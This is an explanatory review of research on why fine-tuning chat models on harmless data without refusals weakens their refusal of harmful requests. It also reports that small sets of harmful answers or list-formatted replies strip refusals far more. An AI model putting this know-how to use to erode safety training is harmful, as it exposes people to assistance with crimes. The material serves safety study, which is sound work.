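# How training data without refusals teaches a language model not to decline

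## What does it mean to learn from something the training data never shows?

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. If someone later trains the model further on ordinary, harmless examples, it may decline less often, even on requests unrelated to those examples. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that refused when a user asked for instructions on robbing a bank. They trained one copy on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with helpful replies, and that copy began to lay out a plan. They trained another copy the same way on school maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K, and it still refused. Neither dataset contains anything about bank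 robbery being acceptable.

A single request could be a fluke, so the researchers tested 288 harmful requests and ran each training three times with different random seeds. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, stood at 0.7% before the extra training. After Alpaca it was 34%, 47% and 59% in the three runs. After the maths problems it was 0.3% every time, which is one request out of 288. (The pair belongs to a larger comparison of 138 fine-tuned models.)

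### How a chat model learns to reply, and to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the tokens so far, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) writes this probability as $p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$. The software running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply ends. A refusal is generated the same way as any other reply. It often opens with something like "I can't", and the tokens that follow depend on that opening.

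The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a huge amount of web text. Pretraining gives it language and knowledge, but no settled role as an assistant. A chat template helps to supply that role by surrounding the user's message with fixed markers that show where the assistant's turn begins. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last of these markers. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) compares templates with and without the markers that Llama 2-Chat normally uses, and finds that fine-tuned models are generally safer with them.

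Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example replies. Each example has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions from the developer), a user message $u_i$ and a target reply $a_i$. With $\theta$ for the model's existing weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as

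$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i];\, \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

Each training example adds one term to the loss, and that term shrinks as the target reply becomes more probable after its prompt. A prompt that is not in the dataset has no term. If training on everyday instructions changes the reply to a question about bank robbery, it does so as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt.

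In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

Developers use all of these to teach refusal. The simplest method is to mix harmful prompts, each with a refusal as its target reply, into ordinary fine-tuning data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making these about 5% of the examples is often enough for the model to reply safely to about 95% of harmful prompts. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers began with supervised examples of safe replies, then used reinforcement fine-tuning against a reward model built specifically for safety. They also had the model write replies under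 a safety instruction, then trained it on those replies without the instruction.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers the generation that includes the model in the bank-robbery example, and describes supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The team collected adversarial prompts, meant to draw out harmful replies, and borderline prompts, which resemble them but deserve a helpful answer. The 8B model needed a larger proportion of safety data than the 70B model to become comparably safe. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented 65B model, also lists a set of prompts to counter over-refusal, which is declining requests that deserve an answer.

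These recipes teach a model when to refuse by showing it requests that call for a refusal alongside similar ones that do not. A dataset for summarising documents or solving equations usually has no such contrast.

### Refusal, abstention and hedging

A model refuses when it turns down a request because fulfilling it would be harmful or against policy, such as a request for help with a bank robbery. It abstains when it withholds a definite answer because nobody could answer the question reliably. For example, a model abstains if a user asks who will win next year's cup final and it replies "there is no way to know yet". Declining includes refusing, abstaining, and not taking an action, such as not searching when a question needs no search. Hedging means giving an answer but marking it as uncertain, as in "the bridge probably opened in 1911, but check a local source". It does not count as declining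 because the model still answers.

Researchers do not use "refusal" and "abstention" consistently. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) call both "refusals", then divide them into cases where the model should not comply and cases where it cannot. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, counts both refusals of harmful requests and expressions of uncertainty as "abstention". A refusal rate from one paper and an abstention rate from another may therefore cover many of the same replies.

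Single replies can also be hard to classify. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates overt refusals from replies that leave the reader to infer that the model will not do as asked, and it treats softening phrases as a separate feature. Cao and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and one of its labels was "deflection", meaning a lecture or a safe alternative that leaves out the requested help. Deflections do not count as harmful compliance, so measured harmful compliance would not change if a model stopped refusing outright and started deflecting.

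### Three kinds of data without refusals

"Training data without refusals" can describe quite different datasets. They differ in whether they contain an occasion to decline, meaning a request that the right reply would decline.

Some data never had such occasions. GSM8K consists of solvable maths problems, and a correct solver has no reason to decline any of them.

Other datasets contained requests that called for a refusal until someone filtered them out along with the refusals. Qi and colleagues did this by matching sensitive phrases, to imitate a user who takes no safety precautions. They removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca's 52,000, and 387 from Dolly, a similar collection of about 15,000. Others filter to clean up the data. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) ran a keyword filter over a general instruction mix so that the model would not learn contradictory styles of refusal,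 and kept about 300,000 examples. *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum* (2023) reports that a similar filter, which matched phrases such as "As an AI", removed 1–2% of the samples.

Compliance data, by contrast, include requests that call for a refusal, and the assistant answers them. An example would be a set of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer.

None of the three datasets contains an example of declining. Only the maths problems and the filtered instructions are omissions, in the sense that they also contain no occasion to decline. The third dataset does contain such occasions, but its responses never decline.

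| Data | Occasions to decline | Declining as a share of all examples | Declining as a share of occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | none | 0 | undefined |
| Filtered instructions | removed, along with the refusals | 0 | undefined |
| Compliance data | present and answered | 0 | 0 |

A norm of declining applies only when a harmful request arrives. A model that followed it perfectly could have written every reply in the maths set or the filtered set, but not the compliance data, which answer harmful requests. Similarly, watching a pharmacist serve only customers with valid prescriptions for a week doesn't show what happens when somebody arrives without one, whereas a single sale without a prescription would be direct evidence that the pharmacist does not always insist on one. The training objective has the same asymmetry, since compliance data add terms that raise the probability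 of answering a harmful request, and omissions add none.

Real filters don't always produce a pure omission. A filter that searches for the wording of refusals removes examples where the assistant declined but not those where it answered a harmful request, so the filtered set may well contain a little compliance data. Incomplete filtering, or none, can also leave refusals in. If Cao and colleagues drew their 1,600 examples at random from the full Alpaca set, around 60 would have been of the safety-related sort that Qi and colleagues removed. The Alpaca half of the bank-robbery example would then probably not be a pure omission, though refusal still weakened.

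In tests by Qi and colleagues, compliance data did far more than omission data to make models answer harmful requests. They measured the share of 330 harmful test requests on which a model's reply earned the worst possible score from a GPT-4 judge. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, that share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after training on the filtered Alpaca set, which has about 50,000 examples that never touch on declining such requests. It rose from 1.8% to 91.8% after training on just 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, the rises were from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.3% to 80.0%. The runs also differed in their system prompts and in the number of passes over the data, so the exact gap means little, but the 91.8% figure would greatly overestimate the effect of omission.

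Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested the distinction more directly, though with examples placed in the prompt instead of in training. They showed four models earlier conversation turns in which an assistant complied with benign requests, harmful requests or a mixture, and then made a new harmful request. With the total number of examples fixed, the mix of benign and harmful examples affected compliance in all four models, which would not happen if they had picked up only a generic pattern of compliance. When the researchers then held the number of harmful examples fixed and added benign ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B complied with fewer harmful requests, OLMo-3.1-32B showed no significant change, and GPT-OSS-20B complied very slightly more.

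The Llama model from the bank-robbery example became more likely to refuse when its prompt contained benign examples, but much less likely to refuse after training on benign examples. Results from prompts evidently do not carry over to training either. Earlier training also matters. An OLMo checkpoint with only supervised fine-tuning did become more compliant as benign examples accumulated, but the effect disappeared after DPO.

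Omission alone cannot explain the opening pair of results, because the maths set is the purer case of omission and it left Llama-3.1-8B's refusals intact. Something else about the Alpaca examples must contribute, perhaps their variety or the style of their replies. Training on maths can also weaken safety, though. The same GSM8K training raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B from 1% to between 24% and 36%, and *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* reports weaker safety in Llama 2-Chat after training on GSM8K with every template tested.

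### When does a change count as a disposition?

A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a particular way under certain conditions. Training could temporarily disrupt a model's behaviour without teaching it a disposition. Before calling weakened refusal a disposition, we would want to see that it persists, appears on new requests, and depends on recognisable conditions.

The effects that Dai and Patel measured do not persist, because they depend on the prompt and end when it is removed. They also depend heavily on the order of the prompt. Gemma-4-31B complied much more often when the harmful examples came immediately before the final request than when they came first. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects are present in every new conversation. These effects also appear to last as training continues. Cao and colleagues tested one run for each combination of model and dataset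 at several points. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 training steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. Qi and colleagues found that the effect declined somewhat with longer training on Alpaca. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one pass over the data to 23.0% after five, which was still about four times its rate before fine-tuning. Both sets of measurements end with the fine-tuning, so they do not show whether later training on something else would restore the refusals.

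In both studies, the effect extended to new harmful requests from separate test sets, which the benign training data had not taught the models how to answer. The effect also recurs across random seeds, although its size varies. Three runs of the same model on the same data differed by a median of 5 points in harmful compliance, and by as many as 26.

The evidence on conditions is thinner. The Llama copy that complied with 59% of harmful requests still withheld help on the other 41%, so it had not simply broken. A broken model would produce nonsense or comply with everything. Qi and colleagues found that requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories, in both models and after every benign dataset. They suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well. If so, the condition would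 depend partly on the model's earlier training and not only on the new data.

A rise in harmful compliance can also come from something other than a change in refusal. Cao and colleagues repeated their training on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Before fine-tuning, it completed its reasoning on 249 of the 288 harmful requests, and its final answers already complied with 44% of them. After training on Alpaca and similar instruction sets, it almost entirely stopped reasoning and answered straight away. The researchers left it out of their main comparison because comparing its compliance before and after training would mix any change in refusal with the effect of losing the reasoning step.

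## How can an absence count as evidence?

A hundred replies with no refusals can be strong evidence that an assistant never refuses if many of the requests called for a refusal, but they are no evidence if none did.

Suppose a share $q$ of requests call for declining, and the assistant declines a share $r$ of those. Each example then shows the assistant declining with probability $qr$. If the examples are independent, the chance that none of $n$ examples does so is

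$$(1 - qr)^n.$$

If one request in twenty calls for declining ($q = 0.05$) and the assistant always declines when it should ($r = 1$), the chance that 100 examples contain no declining is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. An assistant that never declines would produce 100 such examples every time, so seeing them favours "never declines" over "always declines when it should" by about 169 to 1.

If $q = 0$, the chance is exactly 1, whatever the value of $r$. The strictest assistant and the most permissive one produce the same run, so the run isn't evidence for either. When $q$ is small but not zero, a short run is only weak evidence. If one request in a thousand calls for declining, even the strictest assistant has a 90% chance of getting through 100 examples without declining, and that chance drops to 5% after about 3,000 examples.

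This calculation assumes that we see only the replies, but a language model in training receives the requests too. If $k$ of the requests called for declining, the chance of seeing no refusals is $(1-r)^k$, and the other requests don't affect it. An assistant that declines 95% of such requests has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of answering three in a row, but a 100% chance of answering 50,000 requests for recipes, since none of those call for declining. An ideal learner, meaning one that updates exactly as probability theory prescribes, would therefore learn a lot from a few examples of answering requests that called for declining, but nothing about refusal from the absence of such requests, however many were left out.

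If someone filters out every example that contains a refusal, the remaining data contain none, however often the assistant refused. An ideal learner that knew about the filter would ignore the absence of refusals. But fine-tuning gives a model only the remaining examples, with no record of what was removed.

### A learner that ignores occasions

A cruder learner might keep a single estimate of the assistant's refusal rate across all requests. A Beta distribution is a standard way to represent uncertainty about such a rate. Beta$(a, b)$ has a mean of $a/(a+b)$, which serves as the estimate. Each refusal adds one to $a$, and each answer adds one to $b$. If the learner starts from Beta(1, 19), its estimate is 5%. After 100 answers and no refusals, the distribution is Beta(1, 119) and the estimate is 1/120, or about 0.8%. The estimate falls by the same amount whether the 100 requests were about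 arithmetic or fraud.

A more careful learner would keep a separate estimate of how often harmful requests are refused. If that estimate starts at Beta(19, 1), the expected refusal rate is 95%, and 100 answered maths problems don't change it. A hundred answered harmful requests would lower it to 19 in 120, or about 16%.

Neither learner behaves like a real chat model. A learner with one overall rate could not refuse harmful requests while answering everyday ones. Training on maths problems would also weaken its refusals at least as much as training on Alpaca, but maths weakened refusals less than Alpaca did in the Llama model that Cao and colleagues trained. With fully separate estimates, maths problems would not affect refusals at all, yet the same problems weakened OLMo-2-13B's.

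A compromise is to model refusal as the sum of two parts, a general tendency to refuse and an adjustment for the particular request. The natural scale for this sum is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing. The crude learner's fall from 5% to 0.8% is a drop of about 1.8 in log-odds. If the general tendency dropped by that much and the adjustment for harmful requests stayed the same, a 95% chance of refusing a harmful request would become 75%. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a learner can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still lose some refusals by training on harmless ones.

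### How people learn what nobody says

Linguists have studied a similar problem in children for decades. English speakers accept "the meeting lasted one hour" and reject "one hour was lasted by the meeting", although adults rarely tell children that the second sentence is wrong. Never having heard that sentence isn't enough to explain why speakers reject it. As Leong and Linzen (2024) point out in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, most people have never heard "the editor was defenestrated by the writer" either, but they accept it. A learner has to tell forms that are missing because they are wrong from forms that are missing by chance, a problem linguists call Baker's paradox.

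An absence can count as evidence when the missing form had many chances to appear. About one English utterance in ten uses the passive. By the formula above, if a verb allowed the passive and followed that average, a listener who heard it five times would have a 59% chance of never hearing it in the passive. After 100 uses, the chance would be below 1 in 30,000. The lack of passives is therefore informative for a common verb like "last" but not for a rare one like "defenestrate". Researchers call this kind of absence indirect negative evidence.

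Regier and Gahl (2004), in *Learning the unlearnable*, used absence as evidence to challenge a claim that some grammar must be innate. In "I'll play with this red ball and you can play with that one", the word "one" stands for "red ball". A child could mistakenly think it stands for just "ball". Every red ball is a ball, so no sentence of this kind contradicts that reading. But if "one" meant any ball, it should sometimes refer to a blue ball, and in these sentences it never does.

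To turn this into numbers, Regier and Gahl borrowed what the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths call the size principle. If a hypothesis $H$ allows $|H|$ different kinds of observation, all equally likely, then the probability of seeing one particular allowed kind $n$ times is

$$p(e^n \mid H) = \frac{1}{|H|^n}.$$

Hypotheses that allow fewer possibilities therefore gain more support when the observations fit them. A barking dog supports "only dogs bark" more than "animals of all sorts bark", although it fits both. In the ball example, if balls come in two colours and the learner begins with four equally likely hypotheses, one of which is right, five sentences raise the probability of the right one from 25% to 91%. Regier and Gahl estimated from recorded conversations that a child hears such a sentence about every 5.3 hours, so five would take a few days. Their model shows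 that such learning is possible, but it has a perfect memory and considers only four hypotheses, so it doesn't establish that children learn this way.

For refusals, the size principle's implications depend on whether the hypotheses describe replies in general or replies to particular requests. In general, "this assistant gives answers" allows one kind of reply and "this assistant gives answers and refusals" allows two. The second hypothesis therefore gives each answer a probability of one half, and five answers favour the first by 32 to 1. (If refusals are rarer than answers, the one half becomes $1 - qr$, as in the opening formula.) But if the hypotheses describe replies to particular requests, "answer everything" and "answer everything except harmful requests" allow exactly the same replies to a maths problem, so answers to maths problems can't distinguish them, however many there are.

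Later models combined both levels. Leong and Linzen describe a model by Amy Perfors and colleagues (2010) of how verbs like "give" and "donate" are learned. We can say "Lucy gave Divya a bag", but not "Lucy donated Divya the car". The model was hierarchical, meaning it estimated both how each verb behaves and how much verbs vary in general. From a sample of speech to children, it learned which verbs allow both this word order and the one with "to", as in "Lucy gave a bag to Divya".

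Whether people treat an absence as evidence also depends on how they got the examples. Hsu and Griffiths (2009), in *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning*, explained that a generative learner estimates how often each sentence occurs, so a missing sentence is evidence that it is ungrammatical, while a discriminative learner only learns to label sentences as grammatical or not, so a sentence that never came up for labelling is not evidence. Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught adults an invented language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one order and never in another order that was otherwise common. Some participants learned that the grammatical sentences came from an adult speaker of the language, while others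 judged sentences one at a time and got feedback. Both groups saw the same sentences and got the same information about which were grammatical. Participants in the speaker group overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination, while most of those in the feedback group accepted it.

People seem to be reasonably good at telling meaningful gaps in data from coincidental ones. In two experiments reported in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), their judgments roughly matched the predictions of a simple Bayesian model.

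Supervised fine-tuning resembles the feedback condition in that the loss is computed only on the replies, not on how probable each request was. If training on data without refusals still weakens refusal, the likely cause is that the network generalizes what it learns from one request to another, not that it infers anything from the missing requests.

### Entrenchment and preemption

Linguists disagree about which sentences count as indirect negative evidence. According to the entrenchment hypothesis, every ordinary use of "laugh", including "the baby laughed", is evidence against the error "Mom laughed the baby". According to the preemption hypothesis, the evidence comes specifically from sentences like "Mom made the baby laugh", because the speaker chose another form to express the same meaning.

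The same distinction applies to refusals. An answer to a harmful request competes directly with refusing, because the assistant could have refused instead. An answer to a maths problem doesn't compete directly, but it is one more instance of answering. A learner that worked purely by preemption would refuse less after training on answers to harmful requests, but would keep refusing if the training data left such requests out. A learner that worked by entrenchment would refuse less after either kind of training.

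Leong and Linzen tested entrenchment by training language models from scratch on edited text. The models had the architecture of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and learned from 100 million words of web text. The researchers measured the "passive drop", which is how much less probability a model assigns to the passive version of a sentence than to the active one. Each verb's average drop closely matched people's judgements, with a correlation of 0.91.

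They then edited the training data so that verbs that normally allow the passive appeared in it as rarely as verbs that do not. "Drop", for example, appeared 3,279 times in the active and 1,146 times in the passive. They cut the passives to 18, which gave "drop" the same ratio as "last". Across all twelve pairs of verbs, the gap in score between active and passive sentences grew by 2 to 4 points on a log-probability scale for the edited verb, while other verbs did not change significantly. The models usually still accepted the edited verb in the passive more readily than the verb it imitated, so frequency was only part of what they had learned.

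Another experiment used an invented verb that appeared in the training data only in the active voice, between 0 and 2,000 times. The more often the verb appeared, the larger the gap in probability between active and passive sentences became. But sentences containing the verb became more probable in both voices. The passive gained less than the active, so the models didn't learn to avoid it in any absolute sense.

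### Do language models learn by preemption?

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about preemption. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) present causal evidence for it in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* They tested 14 models on 120 combinations of verbs and constructions. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, which is higher for less expected words. For each verb, they subtracted the surprisal of the usual form from that of the unusual one. In LLaMA-2 7B, this difference had a correlation of 0.79 with human judgements.

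They also compared 20 verbs that had one dominant competing form with 20 equally frequent verbs that had none. The gap was 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a competitor and 0.91 for the others. Entrenchment alone would predict similar gaps, because the verbs were equally common.

To test causation, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences per condition, with five random seeds. Tripling the frequency of the usual form for ten verbs widened the gap by 0.73 bits. Making both forms equally frequent narrowed it by 0.43 bits, and tripling the unusual form narrowed it by 0.29 bits. The gap barely changed for control verbs. Tripling the usual form had a larger effect than tripling the unusual one, which the researchers take as a sign of preemption. They acknowledge that the usual forms already dominated pretraining, which could explain some of the difference.

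Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, found no clear preemption for individual verbs. They trained models from scratch on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, and tested six verbs that normally take no object: "go", "laugh", "cry", "sleep", "sneeze" and "smile". For each verb, they removed every sentence like "she made him laugh" from one version of the text, and the same number of other sentences with that verb from another. They trained five models on each version, then measured only the probability each model assigned to the error, such as "Tommy laughed Mary".

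Preemption predicts that removing "made him laugh" will make "laughed him" more probable, but for most verbs the incorrect form became less probable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models treated the competing form as positive evidence. Verbs like "boil" appear in both "she boiled the water" and "she got the water to boil", so a model can learn that the two patterns go together and extend the link to "laugh". They checked this by measuring the probabilities of the correct form and the error before and after each training batch that contained a sentence like "she made him laugh". The two probabilities tended to move in the same direction.

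Removing all 7,452 such sentences, across all verbs at once, did reveal a weak preemption effect. Removing them only for verbs that normally take no object had a similar but usually slightly smaller effect.

The single-verb manipulations were small, which limits what we can conclude from them. "Smile" had 15 of the relevant sentences and "sneeze" had 31. In a repeat with ordinary word endings and a different tokenizer, the results changed sign for exactly those two verbs. Wang and colleagues also note that larger models or datasets might show stronger effects.

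The most convincing explanation for the disagreement is how Guo and colleagues measured the effect. They measured the gap in probability between two forms, and their fine-tuning directly raised the probability of one of them, so the gap would widen even if the error stayed as probable as before. When Wang and colleagues applied the gap measure to their own models, "go", "laugh" and "sneeze" appeared to show preemption, although the error had not become less probable. The timing also differs. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had already formed its preferences, so their experiment shows how those preferences shift, not how the model first acquired them. The two experiments also changed different constructions, which might respond differently.

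The gap measure is a problem for someone studying grammar because it doesn't show whether the error became less acceptable. For refusals, though, the gap is what matters, because the probabilities of all the possible openings of a chat model's reply add up to 1. If openings that answer the request become more likely, refusals become less likely, even if nothing in the data counted against refusing.

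### What the training loss does to a refusal

A language model first gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. It then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $\pi_i$ with the softmax function:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the training example continues with token $t$, the loss is $-\log \pi_t$, which equals $-z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Differentiating with respect to a logit gives

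$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i - y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a step changes it in proportion to $y_i - \pi_i$. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) works through this single-token case before extending it to whole replies.

Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and the reply in the training data starts with "Place". The model had given "Place" a 30% chance, other ways of starting an answer 69.9% in total, and a refusal 0.1%.

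| Opening | Probability before the step | Target | Push on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Place" | 0.300 | 1 | +0.700 |
| Other answers, combined | 0.699 | 0 | −0.699 |
| Refusal | 0.001 | 0 | −0.001 |

The upward push on "Place" is 700 times as strong as the downward push on the refusal. The push on the refusal is weak because the model was already very unlikely to refuse a question about eggs. Nearly all of the downward push is on other ways of answering. Over a whole dataset, the openings that gain most are those that appear in the data more often than the model predicted.

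Some methods do lower the probability of particular replies. Direct preference optimization does this to the worse reply in each pair. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this in a simplified model and finds a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already improbable reply moves probability away from most other replies and towards the one that was most probable to begin with. If someone used refusals as the worse replies to harmless questions, much of the effect might be to make the model's most probable answer even more probable.

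So far the calculation concerns only the prompt in the training data. To reach a harmful request, a change has to travel through the shared weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a paper on reducing over-refusal, uses a formula for this. When training on prompt $x$ with reply $y$, the log-probabilities of the first token after another prompt $x'$ change by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y).$$

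$\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient we just calculated. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a weight change that moves the logits for $x$ also moves the logits for $x'$. If it is zero, training on eggs has no effect on questions about robbery. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average change, weighted by each token's probability. A refusal can therefore become less probable even if its logit doesn't change, as long as the logits of answers rise.

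The grammar experiments show similar spillovers. Exposure to an invented verb in the active voice raised the probability of passive sentences with that verb, and exposure to "made him laugh" tended to raise the probability of "laughed him". Training on answers to harmless questions could likewise raise the probability of answering harmful ones, if the network computes the start of both kinds of answer in similar ways.

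Suppose a harmful request has just two possible openings, a refusal with a logit of 4 and an answer with a logit of 1. The chance of refusal is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1} \approx 0.95.$$

If training raises the answer's logit to 5 and leaves the refusal's at 4, the chance of refusal falls to $e^4/(e^4 + e^5)$, or about 27%, even though whatever produces the refusal logit is as strong as before.

| Refusal logit | Answer logit | Chance of refusal |
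|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 3 | 73% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 27% |

Lowering the refusal logit from 4 to 0 and leaving the answer logit at 1 would also give a 27% chance of refusal, because only the difference between the logits matters. Finding out which change happened requires measurements inside the model, not just its replies. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally after their refusals had weakened.

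The margin between the two logits also affects what a test can detect. Cao and colleagues had each model reply greedily, always choosing the most probable next token. In the two-opening example, a greedy model refuses whether the chance of refusal is 95% or 73%, and answers only once it drops below half. Training could therefore remove most of a model's margin before harmful compliance changed at all. If the refusal logit were 7 instead of 4, the same rise in the answer's logit from 1 to 5 would leave an 88% chance of refusal, and a greedy model would still refuse. Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-13B looked about equally safe before they trained on the maths problems, but their margins may have been quite different, which could be one reason why only OLMo refused less often afterwards.

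## What happens to a chat model trained further without refusals?

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary instruction data weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They suggested that the models had forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against harmlessness. In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson asked in *What is in Your Safe Data?* which of the harmless examples weaken refusals. Researchers have since proposed several factors, including how the examples are phrased, how short the replies are, how closely the data resemble the original safety training, and how fast the model learns.

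In November 2026, Cao and colleagues compared the effects of changing the dataset while keeping the training procedure the same. Their comparison makes these answers easier to judge.

### Five harmless datasets

The study trained seven chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, each on five datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and the programming dataset Code-Alpaca contain instructions with helpful replies. GSM8K and the medical exam dataset MedQA contain questions with known answers.

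Each run used 1,600 examples and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Running each combination with three random seeds produced 105 fine-tuned models. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points from its starting level.

| Dataset | Contents | Runs with weakened refusal | Median change in harmful compliance |
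|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | everyday instructions | 21 of 21 | +22 points |
| Dolly | everyday instructions | 18 of 21 | +22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | programming instructions | 15 of 21 | +15 points |
| GSM8K | maths problems | 3 of 21 | −0.3 points |
| MedQA | medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | −0.7 points |

The three GSM8K exceptions were the three runs of OLMo-2-13B. The median change was one request out of 288 for GSM8K and two for MedQA, so these datasets did not measurably change refusal in most models.

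An eighth model, with a mixture-of-experts design that activates only some of its weights for each token, showed the same split. All nine of its instruction runs weakened refusal, and none of its six maths and medical runs did. Cao and colleagues also trained every weight of two of the original seven models on the three instruction datasets. All 18 of those runs weakened refusal, which brings the total to 84 of 138 runs.

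Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, had a larger effect than LoRA. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34–59% of harmful requests after LoRA training on instructions, and with 54–84% after full training. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the ranges were 23–34% and 41–71%. Nobody fully fine-tuned these two models on the maths or medical questions, so we don't know whether those datasets would still be safe with that method.

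The same data also affected some models far more than others. Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, complied with 24% of harmful requests before the extra training, and Code-Alpaca raised that to between 77% and 92%. Google's Gemma-3-12B started at 7%, and Code-Alpaca raised it only to about 15%. In OLMo-2-13B, Code-Alpaca weakened refusals less than the maths problems did.

Results varied by chance even when the model and dataset stayed the same. Three Code-Alpaca runs of Qwen3-14B had harmful compliance rates of 10%, 13% and 36%. In four of the 40 LoRA combinations of model and dataset, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't. Researchers usually run such experiments only once, with one group of settings, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). A difference of a few points between two datasets in a single-run study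 could easily be due to chance.

### Missing refusals can't be the whole cause

None of these five datasets was designed to teach refusal. In the seven-model comparison, training on the instructions weakened refusal in 54 of 63 runs, but training on the maths and medical questions weakened it in only 3 of 42. This suggests that a lack of refusals in the training data is not enough on its own to weaken refusal.

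If anything, the pattern is the opposite, because Alpaca and Dolly probably contain a few refusals and the maths problems almost certainly contain none.

Omitting refusals could still be necessary for the weakening, even if some other feature of the data causes it. Instructions might weaken refusals only when the data contain too few refusals to counteract them. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because Cao and colleagues did not test a version of Alpaca with many added refusals.

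Alpaca might also be partly compliance data, with some harmful requests that it answers helpfully. Cao and colleagues report no filtering, but He and colleagues used keywords to remove malicious prompts from Alpaca. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, filtered out safety-related prompts before using it as a sample of harmless tasks. These papers don't give the number of harmful requests that Alpaca answers, so such examples may have contributed to the results in the table.

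They are unlikely to be the main cause, though. He et al. removed both malicious prompts and explicit refusals, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples from the remaining data. Over five runs, its harmful compliance rose from 0% to an average of 13%. Training on the whole filtered set raised it to 35%. They counted a reply as compliant only if a GPT-3.5 judge gave it the worst possible score. Keyword filters miss some examples, so the best evidence comes from experiments that keep the content of the examples and change only their form.

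### The same content in a different form

In one such experiment, He and colleagues rewrote the replies in their 100 random Alpaca examples as numbered or bulleted lists. Sometimes this meant little more than adding "1." at the start. Harmful compliance after training rose from 13% to 56%. The rewriting left the requests unchanged and added no harmful content to the replies, so any hidden harmful requests would have been in both versions.

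Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, changed the form of both the requests and the replies. They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat separately on seven datasets with clear right answers, including maths problems, true-or-false questions and multiple-choice exams. After training on each dataset in its usual format, the model complied with none of the requests in a standard set of harmful instructions.

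Next they had another language model reword the same material, turning each question into an instruction and each answer into a full reply. They also tried versions that described the assistant as completely obedient. In six of the seven datasets, at least one of these altered formats raised harmful compliance by 25 points or more. The seventh, a set of true-or-false questions, had little effect in any format.

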